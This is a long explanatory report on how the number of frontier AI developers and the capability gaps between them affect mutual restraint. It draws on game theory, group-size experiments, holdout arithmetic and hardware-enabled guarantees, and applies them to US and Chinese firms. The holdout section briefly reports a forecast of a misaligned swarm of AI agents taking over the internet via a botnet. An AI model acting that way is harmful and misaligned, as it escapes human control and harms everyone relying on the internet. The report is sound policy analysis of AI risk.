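# How the number of AI developers and the gaps between them affect mutual restraint

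## What is mutual restraint, and how many developers would it have to include?

Mutual restraint among AI developers is an arrangement, written or tacit, in which each developer builds or releases AI more slowly or more carefully than it could, on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. A developer is an organisation, usually a company, that trains its own AI models. A developer that holds back loses customers to any rival that doesn't, because the rival gets the better model first. The alternative to restraint is racing, which means developing as fast as possible and taking less care wherever care would slow the work.

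Restraint is measured against what a developer could have done, which outsiders rarely know. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November announcement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models. Earlier that month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. Both reports can be true, because a company can speed up from one year to the next and still go slower than it could.

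### Two rivals and four numbers

Most arguments about restraint involve two equal rivals, a useful starting case because its outcomes fit in a simple table. Suppose developers A and B each choose once between holding back and racing. A then faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label T (temptation) if A races alone, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if A holds back alone. How A ranks these outcomes determines what kind of game it is in.

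In a toy example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If two developers both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 6. If only one races, it wins unless its haste causes a catastrophe, which has probability q. If both race, a catastrophe has probability p, and otherwise each again has an even chance of winning.

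| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma (q = 5%, p = 10%) | Stag hunt (q = 50%, p = 60%) | Chicken (q = 20%, p = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | T = 10(1 − q) | 9.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Holds back | Holds back | R = 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Races | Races | P = 6(1 − p) | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Races | S = 2(1 − q) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The prizes are the same in all three columns. Only the danger differs.

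In the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 5.4 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, A does best by copying B, so A will hold back if it is confident that B will. In chicken (T > R > S > P), named for the game in which two drivers head straight at each other, A does best by doing the opposite of B, so each would like to convince the other that it will race.

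With these prizes, racing alone tempts A as long as q is below 40%. Answering a racer with racing pays unless the second racer cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than a third of what it was. (If the danger is bad enough on both counts, holding back is best whatever B does, and there is no problem left to solve.)

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both sides race. The stag hunt has two, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. Chicken also has two, and in each, one side races and the other gives way. These counts exclude equilibria in which a party chooses at random.

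When the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, each can respond later to what the other does now. This repetition can make restraint an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the parties care enough about later rounds. AI developers get many rounds. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. But repetition helps only while the parties expect another round. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post expects Amodei to keep his word on safety unless superintelligence is only months away, because breaking it sooner would lose trust for very little gain.

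### Who is in the race

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. In December 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are clearly at the frontier. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements, all three released new flagships within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Neon on the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

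Other developers may belong on the list, depending on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. In its table of 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, and Google's best model followed at 50. A month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 led at 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta between them.

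The ranking of developers is different when it is based on user votes. According to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google took the first three places in the last full week of November on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. Meta came fourth, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. ITHome warns that such votes measure taste rather than ability, and it's hard to believe that OpenAI has dropped out of the frontier. Still, Meta is close enough that leaving it out of an agreement would be a risk. The case for including SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is weaker because its Grok 4.7 entered Arena's web-coding table at number 29. The American count is therefore three on a strict reading, or five if Meta and SpaceXAI are included.

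The other developers with a serious claim are Chinese. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The list should also include the phone maker Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the top Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index. Most of these companies publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) of their best models, so anyone can download the models, run them and build on them. This may be becoming less common among the leading companies, since Alibaba sells its newest model, Qwen4-Max, only as an online service. A few American developers also publish weights. Thinking Machines released its small open model Inkling 2 Mini in November, and it scores level with a comparable Chinese model.

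Open weights make developers harder to count. A company that joins an agreement can stop training new models, but it can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and some of those people may be able to improve them.

### How far apart they are

The gap between a leader (the developer with the most capable system) and a laggard (a developer behind it) is the time the laggard would need, at full speed, to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can measure that time directly because it lies in the future, so analysts instead estimate how long ago the leader had the laggard's present capability.

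yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a clean version. Take an open model released on date D with score S, find the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least S, and call D − T the gap. By this method GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model with a score of 51, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached its level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

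The time gap between developers is hard to measure because models arrive in jumps and rarely have equal scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three methods: compare the trailing model with the next higher-scoring frontier model, compare it with the next lower-scoring one, or fit smooth lines through both series and compare the lines. The higher-scoring frontier model came out later than the lower-scoring one, so the first method makes the gap look shorter and the second makes it look longer. yaroslavvb uses a version of the first method.

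Many of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Harder benchmarks carry more information about strong models, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so points can be roughly converted into months.

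According to Amodei's announcement, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's data fit that. Its May 2026 table scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. The spread is about four points, or three and a half months at the current rate of progress, and the margins of error overlap so much that even the order is doubtful.

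The lead also changes hands. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest reign, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes were probably a company overtaking itself, since Epoch's list of record-holders begins with o1-mini and then o1, both from OpenAI. Companies keep the lead for longer than seven weeks, but these figures don't show how much longer.

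*Between closed and open models.* Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At a rate of 14 points a year, however, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures may differ because, just after the best closed models improve sharply, their lead is large in points but still short in months.

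Newer estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September). Each figure covers a single domain, so they don't prove that the overall gap has grown since May. On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12 in October, but the company changed the index that month, and 60% of it is now based on private test sets or held-out answers.

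That change may have made the figure more accurate. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which can degrade the models and make the gap look larger.

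*Between the US and China.* According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Amodei similarly says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap might widen to nine months as export controls have more effect and as US companies make it harder to copy their models by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs). Stanford's AI Index for 2026 compares scores instead, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that it puts the two countries' top models 2.7% apart, though a small difference in scores can take months to close.

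All these estimates date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also argues that followers move fast partly because they have a leader to follow. The leading US companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) removes half of that lead. If that is right, a follower would need more than seven months to close a seven-month gap after the leader stopped. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is thin.

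### Three ways of being unequal

A gap is a difference in developers' positions in the race. Developers also differ in what they stand to gain from winning and in how dangerous they think the race is, and these three differences don't always occur together. The toy example illustrates the effect of each.

Position changes what a developer can expect from a slow race. A leader that would win nine slow races in ten expects 9.2 from mutual restraint, so racing alone tempts it only if q is below 8%. Its rival expects 2.8, and stays tempted until q reaches 72%. (This assumes that racing alone guarantees victory, which a distant laggard could hardly count on.)

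The temptation to race also depends on how much more winning is worth than coming second. If winning is worth 7 and coming second 5, two equal rivals are no longer tempted to race alone once q passes 14%, rather than 40% as before. Real stakes are very uneven. By 80,000 Hours' count, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. It's unclear whether this makes them more or less willing to hold back, because a company with little revenue has less to protect but more to win.

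Developers' beliefs differ when they estimate p and q differently. If A thinks it is in the first column of the table and B thinks it is in the second, A will race regardless, and B will race because A does, although B would prefer to hold back with a partner it trusted. Beliefs about danger can also depend on who is racing. RogerDearnaley, in another comment under StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone on these grounds. If a company thinks its own fast development has an 80% chance of going well, and anyone else's only 60%, stepping aside looks like a bad bet. The argument is coherent, but every developer can apply it to itself.

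### Companies or countries

A state can make a rule for all of its companies at once. The field includes three to five American firms, about seven Chinese ones and a fringe of smaller developers with open models, but counting by country leaves only two players. The two-player table therefore simplifies less when the players are Washington and Beijing than when they are OpenAI and Anthropic, provided that each government can hold its own companies to a promise. States can also act on each other's companies without any agreement. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has pushed back its releases after the US tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips. This kind of pressure slows a developer down, but it isn't restraint.

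The number of developers that mutual restraint must include depends first on how long it is meant to last, because it has to include everyone who could catch up in that time. A slowdown of a few months would have to include the leading American developers, which are all under one government. A year-long slowdown would also have to include the Chinese companies, unless they would slow down anyway without someone to follow. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei making the same point, that a slowdown among democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, and none had a clear answer.

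## Why is restraint harder among many than between two?

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken can all have any number of players, but adding players causes different problems in each. We start with the prisoner's dilemma because it is the only one in which a developer does better by racing whatever the others do.

### The smallest group that gains

The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analyzed the dilemma with many players. His title refers to hockey professionals who played without helmets because the others did, though one of them told *Newsweek* that they would all accept helmets if the league required them.

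Schelling's diagram plots a player's payoff against the number of other players who hold back. One line shows the payoff from racing, and the other shows the payoff from holding back. In the dilemma, both lines rise to the right because everyone benefits from others' restraint, and the racing line is always higher. The left end of the racing line shows the payoff everyone gets if all players race. The restraint line starts below that payoff but eventually rises above it. The number of players who must hold back for this to happen is k, the smallest group that gains by restraint even if everyone else races.

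To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are six developers. When one holds back, it loses 3, and each of the others gains 2 because the danger they all share is lower.

| Other developers holding back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from racing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff from holding back | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In this game of six developers, each always gets 3 more by racing than by holding back, yet each gets 7 if all hold back and 0 if all race. The smallest group whose members do better than under universal racing, k, is 3, because each member then has two partners and gets 1. Such a group isn't necessarily stable, since the three outsiders get 6 each and any member could get 4 by leaving. In a two-player dilemma k can only be 2, so an agreement has to include both developers to be worthwhile.

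Schelling also noticed that a coalition can be so large that those outside it are better off staying out. If three of the six developers commit to restraint, the remaining three get 6 each by racing and would get 7 each if they all joined, so they would gain from a second agreement. If four commit, the remaining two get 8 each by racing and would get only 7 each by joining, so they will stay out even if they can make a binding agreement with each other.

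How k changes as the field grows depends on what restraint achieves. Schelling imagines shipowners who want a lighthouse. A group big enough to split the cost can build one however many other ships use the light, so k stays the same. In a crowded harbour, k rises with the number of owners. Suppose the harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and owners can agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must join, which keeps 30 of their ships running and leaves room for the ten owners who don't. With 120 owners, all must join. AI is probably closer to the harbour, because the danger comes from the development that continues, and each new developer that races uses up some of the safety that the others' restraint creates.

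Grouping the players can change the game. Suppose the six developers form two blocs of three, and each bloc decides as one. If the other bloc holds back, each member gets 7 by holding back and 6 by racing. If the other bloc races, each member gets 1 by holding back and 0 by racing. Both blocs should therefore hold back whatever the other does, although racing was best for each developer deciding separately. This result depends on the numbers used. Schelling shows that two equal blocs formed out of a many-player dilemma can face any of four games: one in which both prefer restraint whatever the other does, a stag hunt, chicken, or another dilemma. The US and Chinese governments may therefore face a different game from the one their companies face.

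### Trusting everyone at once

In a stag hunt a developer wants to hold back if the others will, so the question is how sure it is of them. Suppose that holding back pays 1 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise, while racing pays 0.6 whatever the others do. If each of the other N − 1 developers holds back with probability p, independently of the rest, then all of them do so with probability p^(N−1). Holding back is worthwhile only if

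p^(N−1) > 0.6, or equivalently p > 0.6^(1/(N−1)).

Against a single rival, a developer should hold back only if p exceeds 0.60. That threshold rises to about 0.88 with five developers in the race and about 0.945 with ten. A developer that is 90% sure each rival will hold back should hold back in a field of five, where the chance that all four rivals do so is 66%. In a field of six, that chance falls to 59% and the developer should race, even though each rival is just as trustworthy.

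Independence is a strong assumption. Developers read the same news, and several of them answer to the same government, so their choices may well rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where the others either all hold back or all race, the required probability stays at 0.60 for any N. A law or a joint public commitment could have some of this effect by giving everyone the same grounds for confidence. Schelling argues that communication alone can be enough in a game like this, since a player who expects the others to hold back has no reason to do anything else. In the dilemma such a player still has a reason to race. (The example also assumes that one racer ruins restraint for everybody, which may be too pessimistic.)

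### Waiting for somebody else to yield

In many-player chicken, each developer waits for another to give way. Suppose there will be a catastrophe unless at least one developer gives way. Everyone gets 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is, and a developer that gives way gets 0.3 less. With N developers, there are N equilibria in which exactly one gives way, and each developer prefers those in which another does.

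If the developers can't agree on who should give way, each may leave its choice to chance. Giving way yields a certain payoff of 0.7. Waiting is equally good only if the probability that all the others wait is 0.3, so in equilibrium each developer waits with probability 0.3^(1/(N−1)). With two developers, each gives way 70% of the time, and the catastrophe happens in 9% of cases. With five, each gives way only 26% of the time, and the catastrophe happens in 22% of cases. With ten, the figures are 13% and 26%. A real AI race might need several developers to yield rather than one, which would change these figures, but each developer would still be tempted to wait.

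In Schelling's diagram of this kind of game, players do better by holding back when few others do and by racing when many others hold back, so the lines for the two choices cross. The players settle where the lines meet, with some holding back and others racing, though everyone would be better off if a few more held back. But when a few more do, players who were already holding back may start racing in response. A bloc that knows how the other will react does best to exploit this by holding back less and letting the other make up part of the difference, which reduces total restraint.

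### Retaliation loses its aim

Between two developers, the threat to answer racing with racing can sustain restraint. Among many, racing in reply mostly hurts developers that are still holding back. In the table, each of the six developers gets 7 if all hold back. If one defects, it gets 10 and the others get 5. If one of those five then races in reply, the defector falls to 8, a loss of 2. But the four developers still holding back also lose 2 each, so they bear four-fifths of the damage. The retaliator's own payoff rises from 5 to 8, which makes its punishment look exactly like a second defection.

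*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) describes the "bad apple" hypothesis from earlier research. Many people cooperate only while others do, so one person who refuses can lead others to stop one after another, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who refuses. If one person in ten would refuse, a randomly chosen pair has an 81% chance of containing no such person, and a group of eight has a 43% chance.

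Penalties that fall only on the offender would let a large group retaliate without harming members who cooperated. Xu, Cadsby, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested individual punishment in groups of four and groups of 40. It increased cooperation in both, and by more in the groups of 40, as long as each contribution was worth as much to every member as it was in the small groups. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent might be cutting off one company's supply of chips.

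Anyone who wants to punish an individual has to know who did what. As Schelling notes, enforcement usually depends on whether people can observe each other's choices or only the total. If N developers monitor each other directly, they form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Two developers form one pair, five form ten, and the twelve or so American and Chinese companies at or near the frontier form 66. A shared inspector would cut that to twelve relationships, but all twelve companies would have to trust that inspector with their secrets.

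### Large groups in the laboratory

Experimenters study the many-player stag hunt using the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group picks an effort level from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will pick. A player's score rises with the lowest level picked in the group and falls with the player's own level. For example, each player might score 6 points plus twice the group's minimum, minus their own effort. If all pick 7, each scores 13, and if all pick 1, each scores 7. Someone who picks 7 while another member picks 1 scores just 1. Any level is an equilibrium if everybody picks it. According to MobLab's teaching note on the game, the equilibrium with the highest score is also the riskiest, while the one with the lowest score carries no risk.

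van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had large groups play this game repeatedly and announced the outcome after every round. Choices quickly sank to 1. Pairs who stayed together did well and tended to reach the best outcome. Pairs whose partners changed at random did worse, although they improved somewhat with experience, so part of the advantage of being two seems to come from having the same partner every time. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the pattern to players' uncertainty about what others will choose, which is also what drives the rising threshold for p above.

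Later work mostly agrees. Myung and Romero (2013) list four studies that varied group size and say that coordination typically got harder as groups grew. Weber goes further in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, saying of the earlier experiments that "large groups never coordinate efficiently". He then started with small groups, let them learn to coordinate, and added newcomers who knew the group's history. Some of the resulting large groups kept up a high level of effort that groups starting out large had never reached.

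The speed at which a group grows also affects cooperation. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) merged people from a larger group with a poorer record of cooperation into a small cooperative group. Both newcomers and existing members ended up cooperating and earning more when the newcomers joined one at a time than when they all joined at once. Groups can also grow without an experimenter managing the process. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a minimum-effort game that rewarded size. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities. Small groups formed first, apparently set a norm of full effort, and learned not to overreact when effort occasionally dropped.

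These results favour starting a restraint agreement with two or three developers and admitting others slowly. In the laboratory, however, the founders have time to build trust because people waiting to join can't lower the group's minimum. AI developers outside an agreement are racing against its members from the first day.

### When larger groups gave more

The best-known evidence that larger groups don't necessarily cooperate less comes from public-goods experiments, in which people choose how much to cooperate. Each member of a group receives tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. In a typical version, a token in the private account earns its owner 1 cent, and a token in the group account earns every member a smaller sum, such as 0.3 or 0.75 cents. A member always earns more by keeping a token, but the group earns most if everyone contributes all their tokens.

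Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. At the lower return, groups of four gave 13% of their tokens and groups of ten gave 29%. At the higher return the figures were 50% and 46%, a difference too small to be significant. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, then ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, mostly for course credit and with several days for each round, and went up to groups of 100. Nosenzo and colleagues give these averages for the share of tokens contributed:

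| Return to each member per token | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 40 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.75 cents | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

The likely explanation is that the experimenters held the return to each member constant, so each token given produced a larger total benefit in a larger group. With 50 tokens each and the lower return, full cooperation leaves each member better off than no cooperation by 10 cents per round in a group of four and by $14.50 in a group of 100. Giving is also less risky in a large group. A person who gives one token breaks even if the others give an average of 0.78 tokens each in a group of four, but only about 0.02 each in a group of 100.

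Nosenzo and colleagues found both effects of size in one experiment, with 364 students who stayed in the same groups for ten rounds. At the lower return, groups of eight gave 23% of their tokens and groups of four gave 11%, much as in the earlier work. At the higher return, pairs gave 72%, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. Groups of all four sizes started by giving between 71% and 77%, but giving declined faster in the larger groups. When cooperation starts that high, the larger total benefit has little room to raise it further, so the main visible effect of size is that cooperation is harder to sustain.

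They also cite older experiments on the many-player prisoner's dilemma that kept the private cost and total benefit of cooperating constant as the group grew. Larger groups cooperated less in these experiments, and price-fixing experiments show a similar pattern. Theory doesn't settle when adding members helps cooperation and when it hurts. In the model from Wang and Zudenkova's *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (2014), adding members helps in relatively small groups and hurts in relatively large ones. But in the high-return experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of three already cooperated less than pairs.

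For AI, the effect of adding developers depends largely on how much one developer's restraint is worth to each of the others as the field grows. If a newcomer brings as much danger as each existing developer, its restraint is worth as much as anyone else's, and a larger field has more to gain from an agreement. If instead a roughly fixed amount of dangerous work is spread over more developers, each one's restraint achieves less. The 1994 experiments include a rough match for this second case. A 1-cent token given to the group returned 3 cents in total, either as 0.75 cents to each of four people or as 0.3 cents to each of ten. Groups of four gave 43% of their tokens, while groups of ten gave 26%. Isaac and Walker had similarly concluded in 1988 that larger groups do worse when the return to each member shrinks as the group grows. A new company at the frontier probably resembles the first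 case, while a small developer far behind the frontier probably resembles the second.

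## Does a single holdout spoil restraint for everyone?

The stag-hunt example above assumed that one racer ruins restraint for everyone. Whether a holdout (a developer that never joins the agreement) does that much harm depends on how the dangers from different developers combine and how far behind the holdout is.

### How danger adds up

Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%. Suppose instead that the danger depends only on the most capable system anywhere, and that any of the five could build it. Then the risk doesn't fall until all five stop. Both cases in the table start from the same total risk.

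| Developers still racing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own 2% risk | 9.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Only the most capable system matters | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0% |

A single holdout leaves about a fifth of the risk in the first case and all of it in the second.

Partial restraint probably helps less than the first case suggests. If one developer drops out and the other four hurry to take its customers, each one's risk needs to rise only from 2% to 2.5% to bring the total back to 9.6%. The developers' failures also may not be independent. If all five train their models in similar ways, the models may share a flaw and fail together. If they always fail together, the total risk is 2% whether five developers continue or only one does, so again only the last one to stop reduces it.

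The second case is too harsh, at least for today's dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on each developer's safeguards, and the risk of losing control depends on how carefully it trains its models. If so, four careful developers and one careless one are safer than five careless ones. But some dangers begin only above a certain level of capability. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Every developer above the necessary level adds to this danger, but those below it add little. A holdout far behind the frontier is therefore harmless in this respect for a while, though it is unclear for how long.

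### Weakest links and best shots

Economists usually assume that the total amount of a public good, which everyone enjoys whoever pays for it, is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total can also be the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). A sea wall is a weakest-link good because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. If only the most capable AI system matters, restraint is a weakest-link good too, since the least restrained developer at the frontier builds that system. Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot as the extremes of a range, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. Restraint among AI developers probably falls on the weaker-link side of that range.

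Research on making AI safe is closer to a best-shot good. If one developer finds a better method and publishes it, the others can use it. A holdout that does no such research can't stop them, though it can still decline to use the method.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on how countries supply global public goods, covers mutual restraint in a separate chapter from weakest-link goods. The chapter is about goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint requires no money or skill, so a holdout is usually a country that wants what the others have given up, rather than one too poor to contribute, whose share the others could pay.

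Shirking gains a player little when the good is a weakest-link one, because a player who gives less than the others pulls the total down to its own level and suffers along with them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot ones. Effort collapsed in large groups playing the minimum-effort game, which is also a weakest-link game, but Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players move in sequence, which probably removed much of the uncertainty about what others would do. The incentive not to shirk is weaker for AI developers than in the laboratory, because a holdout that wins the race gets a prize as well as a share of the danger.

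### A holdout that is behind

Suppose a coalition of leading developers is six months ahead of a single holdout, and the holdout keeps going at full speed. If the coalition stops entirely, the holdout catches up after six months. If the coalition slows to half speed, it makes six months' worth of progress in a year while the holdout makes a year's worth, so the holdout catches up after a year. Either way, the frontier is then six months behind where it would have been.

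Whatever speed a coalition chooses, it can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the holdout, though it can choose when the delay occurs. If the coalition moves at a fraction s of full speed, it loses (1 − s) months of progress every month, so a holdout that starts g months behind and moves at full speed draws level after g/(1 − s) months. By then the coalition has lost exactly g months. With a six-month gap, a coalition at nine-tenths speed stays ahead for five years, but the frontier ends up only six months late. After that, the holdout sets the pace and the delay stops growing.

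It matters when a coalition uses its lead, because slowing down is more useful at some times than at others. Amodei argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". By the same reasoning, a coalition should save much of its lead for the period just before AI becomes really dangerous, but it can't use all of it if it wants to stay ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined that American companies with a two-year lead over China might spend six months of it on safety.

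The cap applies to single companies too. Anthropic's rivals are at most a few months behind it, if they are behind at all, and a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the frontier by stopping. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay that contrasts the company with Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay may slow the frontier by even less than the gap allows, because Anthropic postponed only the start of one training run and continued its research. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports a model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) in which the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

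### What moves the cap

The arithmetic assumes that the holdout's speed doesn't depend on the coalition's, but it does if the holdout is following the coalition, as Chinese developers partly are. ChinaTalk points out that, besides using distillation, they can read about techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old.

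Suppose that a share a of the holdout's speed is independent of the coalition and the rest rises and falls with the coalition's speed. When the coalition slows to a fraction s of its original speed, the holdout slows to a + (1 − a)s and gains a(1 − s) months on the coalition each month. By the time the holdout closes a gap of g months, the coalition has delayed its own progress by g/a months, whatever s is. With a gap of six months and half of the holdout's speed independent, the cap on the delay is a year. Any value of a below one raises the cap, but nobody has measured a for China. The estimate that distillation halves the American lead concerns the size of the gap, not China's speed.

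Governments and companies can try to slow the holdout directly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to ban exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block remote access from China to data centres, and strengthen measures against distillation. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls slowed Chinese progress within weeks, which is very soon for a reliable judgement. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers collect 90–99% less data now that the company hides its models' full reasoning. Anthropic expects people to find ways round this. Hiding the reasoning also gives the least protection to coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because customers can still see each action the model takes.

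How the coalition slows down also matters. If American companies kept building at full speed but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during the delay, and, according to ChinaTalk, the true gap might hold steady or even widen. The delay would also help against misuse by customers. But the most capable system would exist inside a company just as early as before, so the delay would do nothing about a model that is dangerous to its own developer.

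Theft lowers the cap on how long a coalition can pause. If a holdout six months behind steals the leader's weights two months into a full stop, the coalition loses its lead after two months instead of six. The loss could be smaller, since the thief may still lack the knowledge to build the next model. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to protect the new model's weights better, which makes sense because a lead isn't worth much if a rival can steal it. Secret work lowers the cap too. If a coalition plans a six-month stop because it thinks the holdout is six months behind, but the holdout has an unreleased model only three months behind, the coalition will lose its lead halfway through the stop.

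### Holdouts and defectors

A defector, unlike a holdout, joins the agreement and then breaks it. It can start from the frontier, so the others can't rely on a gap to protect them. The detection lag, the time between the breach and its discovery, limits the defector's advantage. If everyone has stopped and one member secretly resumes at full speed, a four-month lag gives it a four-month lead. If the others are running at half speed instead, the same lag gives it a two-month lead. A holdout races openly, so the coalition can at least plan around it.

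Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when defection pays. They study two rival states whose AI chips carry a tamper-resistant processor, which can prove how the owner has used the chip or block forbidden uses. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning a race is worth V. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first defector wins a race that doesn't, neither state gains by defecting as long as

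V × (1 − p) × w < 1.

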